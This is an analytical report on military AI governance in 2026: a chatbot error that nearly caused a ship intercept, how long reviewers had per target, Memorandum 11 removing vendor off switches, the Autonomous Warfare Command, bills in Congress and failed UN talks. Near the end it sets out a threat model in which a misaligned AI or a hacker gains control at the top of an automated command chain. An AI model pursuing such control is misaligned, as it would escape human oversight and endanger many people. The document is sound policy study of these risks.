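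Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the original error. An officer might have doubted a chatbot's answer on a screen, but the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). News accounts differ on who made the mistake. Schuler says the chatbot misidentified the cargo, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst.

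Acting on the chatbot's error, the military began preparing to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered the mistake.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating says CNN's report doesn't explain how officials eventually found the error. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the story rests on anonymous sources. One of them said the episode "almost started a war", but that is a judgment about what China would have done next.

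In this case the AI had no access to a weapon in any ordinary sense. It answered a question about cargo and tidied up a document. People made every later decision, and would have continued to do so while boarding the ship. The incident would have met the direct-access criterion only on its loosest reading, not under a strict rule about who fires.

A person caught the mistake, which supports human review, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Intercepting a ship takes time to prepare, and a clash with China is serious enough to make officials double-check. That check also doesn't seem to have been part of a common procedure. According to Schuler's account of the CNN report, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

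### How long a reviewer had

US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the war, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (5 March 2026). The school at Minab was one of those first 1,000 targets. Cooper called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

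A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Several people can review targets at once, though, so the time for each one depends on how many reviewers there are. The published accounts give no number, and any figure is therefore an assumption. The calculation is:

minutes per check = (reviewers × hours each works × 60) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

Ten reviewers who each work 12 hours have 7,200 minutes in total, so they can spend 7.2 minutes on each of 1,000 targets if only one reviewer checks each target. The table gives the result for other numbers of reviewers. Its last column uses 250 targets a day, roughly the pace of the following days if US forces hit the second thousand targets over about four days.

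| Reviewers, each working 12 hours | 1,000 targets, one check each | 1,000 targets, three checks each | 250 targets, one check each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.4 minutes | 29 seconds | 5.8 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These figures depend on several other assumptions:

- Reviewers check every target on the day of the strike.
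- They work without breaks and do nothing else.
- Every target takes equally long and needs one decision, however many missiles the attack uses.
- Reviewers approve everything they see. If they rejected one target in five, they would have to check 1,250 to approve 1,000, and ten reviewers would have less than six minutes for each.

The first assumption is the most doubtful. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, and officers may have spent hours on a fixed installation months earlier. If they had finished reviewing half of the targets in advance, the times in the table would double. But Maven also generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day, and reviewers can't have taken their time over all of those.

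The number of strikes doesn't rule out careful review. Forty-two reviewers could have divided the targets and spent half an hour on each, and the US military could surely find 42 people. The shortage is more likely to be of senior officers, a few of whom may have to approve everything. If all 1,000 strikes needed approval from whichever officer was on duty, that officer had an average of 86 seconds for each.

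This case also shows how little a short minimum decision time would achieve. ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds for a human decision applies to autonomous engagements, whereas Maven's users were supposed to choose the targets themselves. If the rule had applied to them, one officer could have met it for all 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.

More time for review would not necessarily have saved the school either. A reviewer with an hour but only the outdated file would still have seen an ordinary military target. Extra time helps only if the reviewer can check another source, such as a recent photograph or the note that the military missed.

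### When approval changes nothing

A system formally stays on the fourth rung if a person must separately click "approve". Critics argue that the click isn't really separate if the person has no time to think, or has only the information the software supplies. The system then has direct access in practice, although the procedure still includes a human.

The best-known example is Israel's campaign in Gaza. Keating cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected members of Hamas and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. If a system with that error rate nominates 1,000 targets, 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch five of those, they approve the other 95. All 100 would go through if the software were connected directly to the weapons, so the reviewers add a delay but very little protection.

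Keating points out that people who trust a human in the loop often have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on to his superiors. His case shows that a person can overrule a machine, but he knew that the warning came from a computer. The officers who received the report about the Chinese ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified its cargo.

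Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see the data behind it. So even an approver who is neither lazy nor rushed can defer to an assessment because they see no reason to doubt it.

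Congress heard similar concerns on 16 September, two days before CNN's disclosure. On the hearing's official page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission asked about decision support systems as well as autonomous targeting, and warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

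The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, which run these systems.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) responds to the same worry by calling for the speed and scale of military systems to stay within "the cognitive capacities of users", and for states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". This is a better test than whether an approver is present. An inspector could partly measure it by adding known errors to a list of targets during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject almost none, the system is on the fifth rung, regardless of the procedure in its manual.

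### Fewer errors and accountable commanders

Supporters of military AI reply that it should be compared with unaided people, who also bomb the wrong buildings. If Semafor's sources are right, people caused the failure at Minab by overlooking a change that software might have noticed. ARI wants tighter limits but accepts that there is a serious case for using AI in data processing, targeting and decision support, because it can handle information faster and at a larger scale than any human team. Keating also notes that total errors tend to fall as systems become more automated, though people cause a larger share of the errors that remain.

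This reply is plausible, but it concerns only the error rate, and the number of people killed by mistake also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose unaided staff can approve 250 targets a day and get 2% of them wrong, which is five mistakes a day. If AI halves the error rate and lets the same staff approve 1,000 targets a day, they make ten. Supporters could answer that the force would have hit the same 1,000 targets anyway over four days, in which case AI has reduced the total from 20 mistakes to ten. Which comparison is fair depends on whether AI only makes the same strikes happen sooner or leads commanders to order strikes they otherwise wouldn't have.

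Speed has military value. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that during the Second World War and the Vietnam War, it could take up to six months to go from collecting intelligence to bombing a target. Old records do more damage in a slow process because the target has longer to change. In principle, a fast system could therefore be safer, if it checks recent information as quickly as it produces coordinates. The upgrade to Maven after Minab seems to be an attempt to do this.

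The other part of the reply is that commanders remain accountable. The Pentagon's AI principles make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgment, and an officer who relies on an AI system's output still has that responsibility. But holding an officer responsible requires a record of who checked what, and the public still doesn't have one for Minab.

In September, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons demanded that inspectors general investigate both Minab and the Chinese ship. They also wanted to know whether other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They accused the agencies of putting faster adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance". Their letter relied on press reports of both incidents, which it did not independently verify.

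*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that misunderstandings about AI's role in the Iran strikes obscure the deeper question of how fast armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed. If that is the main problem, a commander could switch off the AI, but could also strike fewer targets a day, assign more reviewers, or require a new image of each building before attacking it.

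The Pentagon showed no sign of wanting to switch Maven off. Palantir modified the software, and by early October Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI.

The clearest case of a developer intervening against the use of its model for targeting involved an Iran-linked actor. Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted the actor, who had used Claude to track American naval forces from public information and compile targeting material. Anthropic could detect that misuse and act on it, but it had no comparable view of how US forces were using Claude inside Maven.

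## The US order against vendor off switches, June to December 2026

During the Iran war, Anthropic could not see how US forces were using Claude or shut it down. On 5 June 2026, President Trump made that arrangement a rule for every supplier by signing Memorandum 11, an order on AI for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. The order, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs these agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that no company can cut off their access to it.

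### What suppliers may no longer do

Agencies must use contract clauses "or other means" to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can stop them using an AI system that people depend on for their missions. The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a supplier that built a remote off switch would be in breach even if it promised never to use it. The rule also covers many systems besides weapons, such as a model that translates intercepted messages, if a mission depends on them. A developer could not keep an off switch even if it intended to use it only when its model was connected to a weapons launcher.

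The memorandum's wording leaves some doubt about whether a company could hold an off switch with government approval. It bars a company from having the power to "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" such a system. Read literally, the approval exception covers only modifications, so a company could never hold an off switch, even if the Pentagon asked it to keep one as a backup. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes a looser rule, probably the one the drafters meant, under which a company could disable a system with prior approval.

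It is less clear whether a usage policy breaks the rule. No technical mechanism enforced Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare, but a company that can go to court over a contract term has some power to prevent a use. In its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Council on Foreign Relations interprets the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. The memorandum's text is vaguer. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, which also include a ban on building ideological bias into AI.

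A developer could also train its model to refuse certain requests, without a switch or a contract clause. The memorandum requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that somebody can shape their internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. A model that always refused to select a human target would arguably fail that requirement if selecting targets were the objective.

The penalty applies to subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Agencies must terminate the contracts either "for default", which assigns fault to the company, or "for convenience", which doesn't. The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal isn't enough, but the memorandum doesn't specify a number of incidents or give the company a hearing. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for operational needs or testing, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.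 Without these exceptions, the rule could force an agency to stop using a system it relied on, which is the kind of disruption the rule is meant to prevent.

| Way of stopping or limiting a system | Who has it | Position under Memorandum 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shutting down a model in use | Developer | Barred, perhaps unless the government approves |
| Changing a model in use | Developer | Allowed only with the government's knowledge and approval |
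| Enforcing a usage policy | Developer | Unclear, and may cost the company its contracts |
| Declining to sell, or to supply the next version | Developer | Not expressly barred |
| Monitoring a system and correcting it | Agencies and commanders | Required |
| Ending the contract | Agencies | Required for repeated breaches, unless waived |

The memorandum therefore leaves developers freer to withhold a model than to withdraw one. They can still decline to sell a model to the armed forces, though the D.C. Circuit later counted the Pentagon's dependence on new versions among the reasons for excluding Anthropic. But the memorandum makes refusing less effective, because it gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several suppliers. Losing one model barely slows the work if two others on the same network can already do the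 same job.

### The government's own off switch

The memorandum moves the off switch from vendors to the government. Every AI system that the agencies adopt must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor how a system operates and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, takes this to mean that a system must be "severable the moment it goes wrong". His reading goes a little further than the text, since corrective action could also mean a software patch or a new instruction to operators. The Pentagon's own 2020 principle is more explicit, calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system.

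It makes sense for the people using a weapon to have the off switch, because they can see what the system is connected to and a developer often can't. An officer who notices that the software is sending coordinates straight to a missile battery can have somebody disconnect that link without disabling the model elsewhere.

Developers are better placed to notice some other faults, because they see how a model behaves for many customers. Suppose a civilian customer discovers that a model mistakes grain lorries for missile launchers in low light, and US forces are using the same model to find launchers. The developer can warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but it can't stop the copy in the field. The memorandum's public text doesn't require the developer to give that warning, or an official to answer it within a set time. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term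 again. The rules on incidents may be in the classified annex that the memorandum orders, or the definition may be left over from an earlier draft.

A tripwire on weapons access needs a party that can notice the access, can stop it, and is willing to act. Before the transfer, Anthropic was willing but could neither notice the access nor stop it. The government can do both on its own networks, but it is usually the party that wanted the system connected to weapons. Its switch is therefore much more useful against a weapon that malfunctions than against one that works as planned.

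### Systems that must not fail in battle

The argument for Memorandum 11 is clearest in air defence. If software that tracks incoming missiles stopped working because its supplier objected to something the army had done elsewhere, soldiers who had no part in the dispute could die. An enemy could also steal the supplier's credentials and use the remote switch to turn the software off. The memorandum's reference to any "commercial entity or adversary" covers both dangers.

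Nguyen explains that this worries the agencies so much because they run on computing infrastructure they don't own and models they didn't build and can't replicate. He sees the memorandum as an attempt to gain leverage over the owners through large contracts, shared security research and the threat of termination. The White House blames Biden's policy for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies" and points to May 2026 agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

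This is a persuasive reason to deny suppliers an off switch for any system whose sudden loss could kill the people relying on it. It is weaker for a model that summarises drone footage, because an analyst who loses the summary can watch the video. The memorandum applies the same rule to both if a mission depends on them. A narrower rule could, for example, have let suppliers suspend a planning tool after a week's notice while forbidding any interference with air defence.

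The administration's other argument, which the Pentagon had already made against Anthropic, is that elected officials should decide. The White House says that authority over the armed forces passes from voters to the president and then down to the troops, and that commanders and agency heads remain answerable for how their people use AI. Few critics of the memorandum dispute this, but voters can only judge what they know about. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review in Directive 3000.09.

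Some advocates of tighter limits welcomed the order. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed a five-second minimum for human decisions, praised its calls for updated military AI policies and more technical staff (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

### Who decides what is lawful

Nguyen thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system, but not what the government may lawfully do with it. The memorandum leaves the rules on weapons to a later revision. It also doesn't settle whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the limits on the system's use. He thinks Congress should, and wants it to write the main parts of the memorandum into law, along with the revised weapons rules once they exist.

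Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He agrees that people in the chain of command should be responsible for military AI. But he questions whether anyone will believe that this administration means to follow its own rules after 18 months of acting as though executive power had no limits. He also asks how the United States benefits from depriving itself of the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

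This is a serious problem for a government off switch. With a contract restriction, somebody outside the government has a reason to object. If officials make the rule, monitor compliance and decide on the response, the arrangement depends entirely on those officials. Testing raises a similar concern. According to Nguyen, Biden's framework sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the new approach moves testing into the national security agencies. Those agencies know their missions better than outsiders do, but they also want the systems to pass.

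The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected to what the order removed. Memorandum 11 rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that the new order has nothing comparable to the 2024 memorandum's companion framework, which also singled out some uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum standards for managing risk. EPIC adds that the new order refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

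EPIC's main concern is surveillance, but the framework's rule on keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions also seems to have lapsed on 5 June. This doesn't mean that anyone plans to automate a nuclear launch. The order's public text contains no replacement for the rule, but there may be one in the classified annex or in the new policy on AI in national security systems, which Memorandum 11 required within 90 days.

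### The overdue update of Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. As of early December, the latest public version was still the one from 2023, which provides for exemptions, waivers and review by senior officials. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it.

The update must be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which could make the rules looser or stricter. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official in a hurry might count the senior review as one. Agencies must also make AI systems reliable and controllable, which could justify stricter testing. Horowitz calls an update common sense, given how fast the technology is changing, and thinks a clearer document would help the public. He adds that everything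 depends on the update's substance, which was unknown when he wrote in the summer and is still unknown.

Much of the argument is about what should count as an autonomous weapon. CSIS proposes including targeting software and cites Memorandum 11, which treats AI as a stack of layers, from chips to applications, and requires control over the AI system as well as the munition. If the directive covers only the munition, the software layer that chooses the target would not be reviewed. Just Security is more cautious and argues that the existing definitions need an update but not an overhaul.

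Suppose a program in a data centre identifies the truck by the wood as a launcher and sends its coordinates to a missile, which flies to them. Under the 2023 text, someone could argue that the program is not a weapon system and that the missile is not autonomous because it doesn't select the target. The CSIS definition covers the program, because the program can select and engage a target without a person. But CSIS also uses a looser wording, under which officials would have to review thousands of tools that only summarise footage, and would probably approve most of them without examining them.

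The update could also define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's vague standard for human involvement. A Senate committee has tried to define the phrase in its draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the Pentagon can do so without waiting for a law.

Pentagon spokespeople may not know what the current text requires. A defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This repeats the old mistake about the phrase "in the loop", which Horowitz's office left out on purpose. If the official meant this as a statement of policy, the update could add the requirement to the directive. That would make it much stricter than the 2023 version, and would forbid the automatic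 mode of the Phalanx guns on navy ships unless the Pentagon made an exception for such defences.

Members of Congress have mostly worried about haste. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, asked how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that US forces depend on other countries for bases and airspace, and that a government might withdraw access if a weapon killed civilians on its territory. An enemy could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

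NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Gallego's broader objection that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, was more concerned that any policy would be out of date within six months and that the United States would have to respond to its adversaries' new weapons. Both points are reasonable, but the frequent changes Rounds expects would also weaken the rule as a limit, because a company that accepts "all lawful uses" has agreed to a standard that officials may rewrite every year.

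NOTUS also reports that Horowitz was not especially worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. This is a good answer to the fear that US troops will be hurt in accidents, since soldiers have every reason to reject a drone that might attack them. It is less convincing about civilians abroad, because a weapon can be reliable enough to satisfy its users and still make mistakes that mainly harm other people.

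### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, when the update was four weeks overdue, at least publicly, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the command's purpose as the rapid adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across all the armed forces. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale", so that troops, engineers and companies could keep adapting drones to what happens in combat. The command is to have "service-like authorities", presumably some of the army's or navy's powers to buy equipment and train people.

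Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the command would be the military's 12th combatant command. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service would set up its own component. The services are also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

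In December the command was still mostly a plan. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, has a year to set it up. A memo from the two men dated 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, states that the Pentagon has approved the command's mission. It sets these deadlines:

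- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on robotics careers
- 31 December 2026: consult Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate its first permanent commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The Senate committee's draft defence bill includes a robotics command of its own, so the idea has some support. West and Strasiser wrote that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the legislation.

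Nobody has published a count of the AI systems that can fire without approval, so it is impossible to say how many the command will add. Spending plans give a rough idea of the ambition. CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon body that buys drones, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much. However, Congress doesn't have to grant the request, and much of the money could go to drones that a person steers.

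Drones require many people to operate, which is a better reason to expect AI systems to get more access to weapons. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike takes three to six people for each small attack drone that hits a target. A force would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to carry out 1,000 such strikes at once. Software can reduce that number by flying the drones and finding the targets. But if one person supervised 20 drones and each found a target within the same ten minutes, the supervisor would have 30 seconds for each decision, or six seconds with 100 drones. A commander could limit how many drones attack at once, or let them attack without a person's approval.

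The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", meaning that cheap American weapons should destroy expensive enemy ones. Neither aim strictly requires a drone to choose its own target, but paying several people to operate each cheap drone makes both harder to achieve.

A single command could also make the government's off switch easier to use. The services now buy and run their own systems, but if a software update made drones misidentify vehicles, one headquarters could tell every unit to stop using the update. The command could also keep the missing count of weapons that can fire without approval. Public descriptions of the command don't mention either task.

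### Too few people to check

The Pentagon needs people who can test and monitor AI weapons in order to control them, and it was short of such people before the memorandum gave it more to do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the office that oversees responsible use of AI in the armed forces. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

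A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI, had kept it from meeting. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The office that tests weapons under realistic conditions may shrink as well. The Arms Control Association reported that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

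These figures don't prove that the government can't control its AI. The staffing numbers predate Memorandum 11, which calls for faster hiring of technical experts, an AI test range and standard evaluation methods. Operators and commanders, not the oversight office, control the off switch on any particular weapon. But operators can recognise a failure only if they know how the system fails, and that knowledge comes from testing. By barring suppliers from stopping a faulty system, the government has taken on more of the work of finding faults.

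### Trump's support for a kill switch

Seven weeks before he signed the memorandum, Trump had backed an off switch for AI. In a Fox Business interview aired on 15 April 2026, he was asked whether AI needed safeguards or a "kill switch" and replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). The institute, which campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, welcomed the remark and connected the issue to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had caused alarm that month.

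Trump's remark is consistent with his order. He said that a switch should exist, but in the quoted words he didn't say who should hold it, and the memorandum requires the government to be able to correct the systems it uses. Both would fit a policy in which every powerful AI has an off switch and the government alone controls the switch on military systems. Trump may not have worked this out in advance, since his remark was only three words in an interview.

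The two could still clash in an emergency. A kill switch is most useful when the developer can act at once, for example after finding that one of its models is deceiving users. The developer could shut down the commercial copies that it runs itself, but to shut down a military copy it would have to convince an official who might be in the middle of an operation. That would slow the shutdown, though the delay might be justified because an abrupt shutdown could also lead to deaths.

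The switch that the Future of Life Institute wants would be harder to reconcile with the order. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, argued that software safeguards aren't enough and that the chips running advanced AI should have security features for shutting a model down remotely, much as an owner can disable a lost iPhone. He thinks Nvidia could build this at scale. If Nvidia could disable a chip running a military system, it would have the power that Memorandum 11 denies to commercial entities. This conflict wouldn't arise if only the government could trigger the shutdown.

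## Proposals for limits that can be enforced, 2024 to 2026

Memorandum 11 bars suppliers from holding an off switch for military AI, so any limit on its access to weapons has to come from elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2026, people proposed putting limits into US law, a UN treaty, the design of military command systems, the chips that run AI, or promises that developers and governments make in advance.

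The table rates these proposals against the five conditions for a working tripwire. None of them meets all five.

| Proposal | Is the access defined? | Can someone notice it? | Can someone act? | Is that party willing? | Would acting change the outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US law (Senate draft) | Partly, through "appropriate" human judgment | Partly, through records and incident reports | Yes, operators | Mainly when a weapon malfunctions | For US forces only |
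| UN treaty | Not yet | No method agreed | Not yet | Russia and the United States are not | Yes, if the major powers joined |
| Nuclear-style command safeguards | Partly, as limits on who can order how much force | Yes, weapons reject invalid orders | Yes | Yes, except for checks on the top commander | It would limit the damage |
| Licensed chips | No | No, a chip can't tell what its outputs control | Yes, over licensed chips | Depends on who issues the licences | Hardly, for small drones |
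| If-then commitments | Yes, if well written | Depends on who can see the system | Depends on who makes the promise | Less so under competition | Depends on whether others follow |

### Bills on autonomous weapons

The proposal closest to becoming law is in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets US military policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send its draft to the full Senate, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The draft would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force. It would also bar AI from applying such force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

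That headline overstates the draft bill, as does Small Wars Journal's claim that it would stop the Pentagon from taking people out of the "kill chain". The phrase about appropriate judgment comes from Directive 3000.09, which lets a weapon choose its own targets if a commander has exercised enough judgment beforehand. A weapon with direct access could therefore be lawful under the bill. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, the Arms Control Association reports.

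The draft is stricter about stopping a weapon than Directive 3000.09, which requires a way to halt an attack only for supervised weapons. Every system the draft covers would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also have to keep records of how it selected targets. Read strictly, the draft would forbid Horowitz's imagined air-to-air missile, because nobody could overrule it after launch. The committee probably didn't intend that, given its enthusiasm for autonomy.

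Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, wrote much of the text of the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill. Its stated aims include both "maximizing autonomy" and reviewing it. According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), the bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". This is an odd point at which to drop the override, because operators of a reliable weapon would need it less often but would still need it if the weapon failed in one attack out of ten thousand.

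Adam Schiff, another Democrat, proposed a more detailed requirement for an off switch. His bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would require clear procedures for operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. Most autonomous weapons would need a new review if their algorithms changed materially, so an update that lets a drone fire without approval should trigger one.

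Schiff's bill would also allow an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications to attack only targets that a person had already selected. If the enemy jammed a drone's radio link, the drone could still attack the truck an officer had selected, but not a second launcher that it found by itself. This is one of the clearest limits on direct access in any of the bills. Engineers would build the limit into the drone, so nobody would have to notice a breach in time to stop it.

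The bill defines an autonomous weapon less carefully, as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon's definition requires both selecting and engaging. Under the bill's wording, a weapon that only identifies targets would count as autonomous, although the bill also lists identification as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. Schiff introduced the bill on 8 June, but the committee used the Coons and Reed text as its main model.

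### Nuclear launch and reports to Congress

The committee's draft bans AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Schiff's bill would also help against false warnings of an attack, because it keeps a human involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, as the rescinded 2024 framework did. Kirsten Gillibrand, also a Democrat, proposed a separate ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out.

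Congress has so far done more to find out about autonomous weapons than to limit them. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe three existing laws. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. It must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the last defence bill, it must send an unclassified notice within 30 days of waiving the directive, explaining why and for how long. Some members of Congress should therefore know if the Pentagon has issued its overdue update to the directive without announcing it.

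These laws leave gaps. The Pentagon doesn't have to send a new notice when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring one. A separate law orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but not until January 2028. A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a program that 40 people use to direct armed drones would not qualify.

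The House also passed a version of the defence bill. The draft that Basumallik and colleagues examined in July gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which must include procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Negotiators were still working on the final bill on 8 December 2026, according to a Washington Post report cited in Anadolu Agency's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial Israel defense integration plan* (2026). They expected to drop provisions on defence cooperation with Israel, and they could also change or remove the Senate committee's wording on weapons before the bill becomes law.

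### The Geneva conference

A US law would leave other countries free to arm AI. A treaty could bind them too, but UN talks in Geneva in November 2026 failed to produce a mandate to negotiate one.

More than 100 states wanted new law, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. But the talks take place under the conventional weapons treaty, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After an all-night session, the conference ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might carry no legal obligations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks will continue until 2028.

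News reports differ on who was responsible. The Guardian and Stanciuc emphasise Russia's objections, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both the United States and Russia. Both accounts could be true if Russia made the decisive objection to a mandate that neither country wanted.

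Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, because a drone that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't. Countries that want a ban could negotiate outside the UN consensus rule, as supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty did. That would probably be faster, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they might stay out of this one too.

### Three safeguards from nuclear command

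In *Single points of failure in military AI command* (2026), Stefan Torges of the research organisation Forethought is concerned more with how much force one order can control than with whether an AI can fire. In today's armed forces, a commander needs thousands of people to carry out an order, and they can question it, delay it, or refuse if it is plainly illegal. Torges argues that replacing them with obedient machines removes this protection.

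In his account, one crewed aircraft first directs several drones, which replace pilots who could have refused an order. Then a lead drone receives a general task, such as suppressing air defences in an area, and assigns the individual attacks itself. Higher-level systems could later coordinate many such groups, until one person commands the whole force with nobody in between. An outside hacker, an insider planning a coup, or a misaligned AI would then only need to gain control at the top. The risk grows well before that point, because fewer people and systems control a decisive share of the weapons.

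Countries with nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem, since a few people control enormous force. Torges proposes adapting three of their safeguards.

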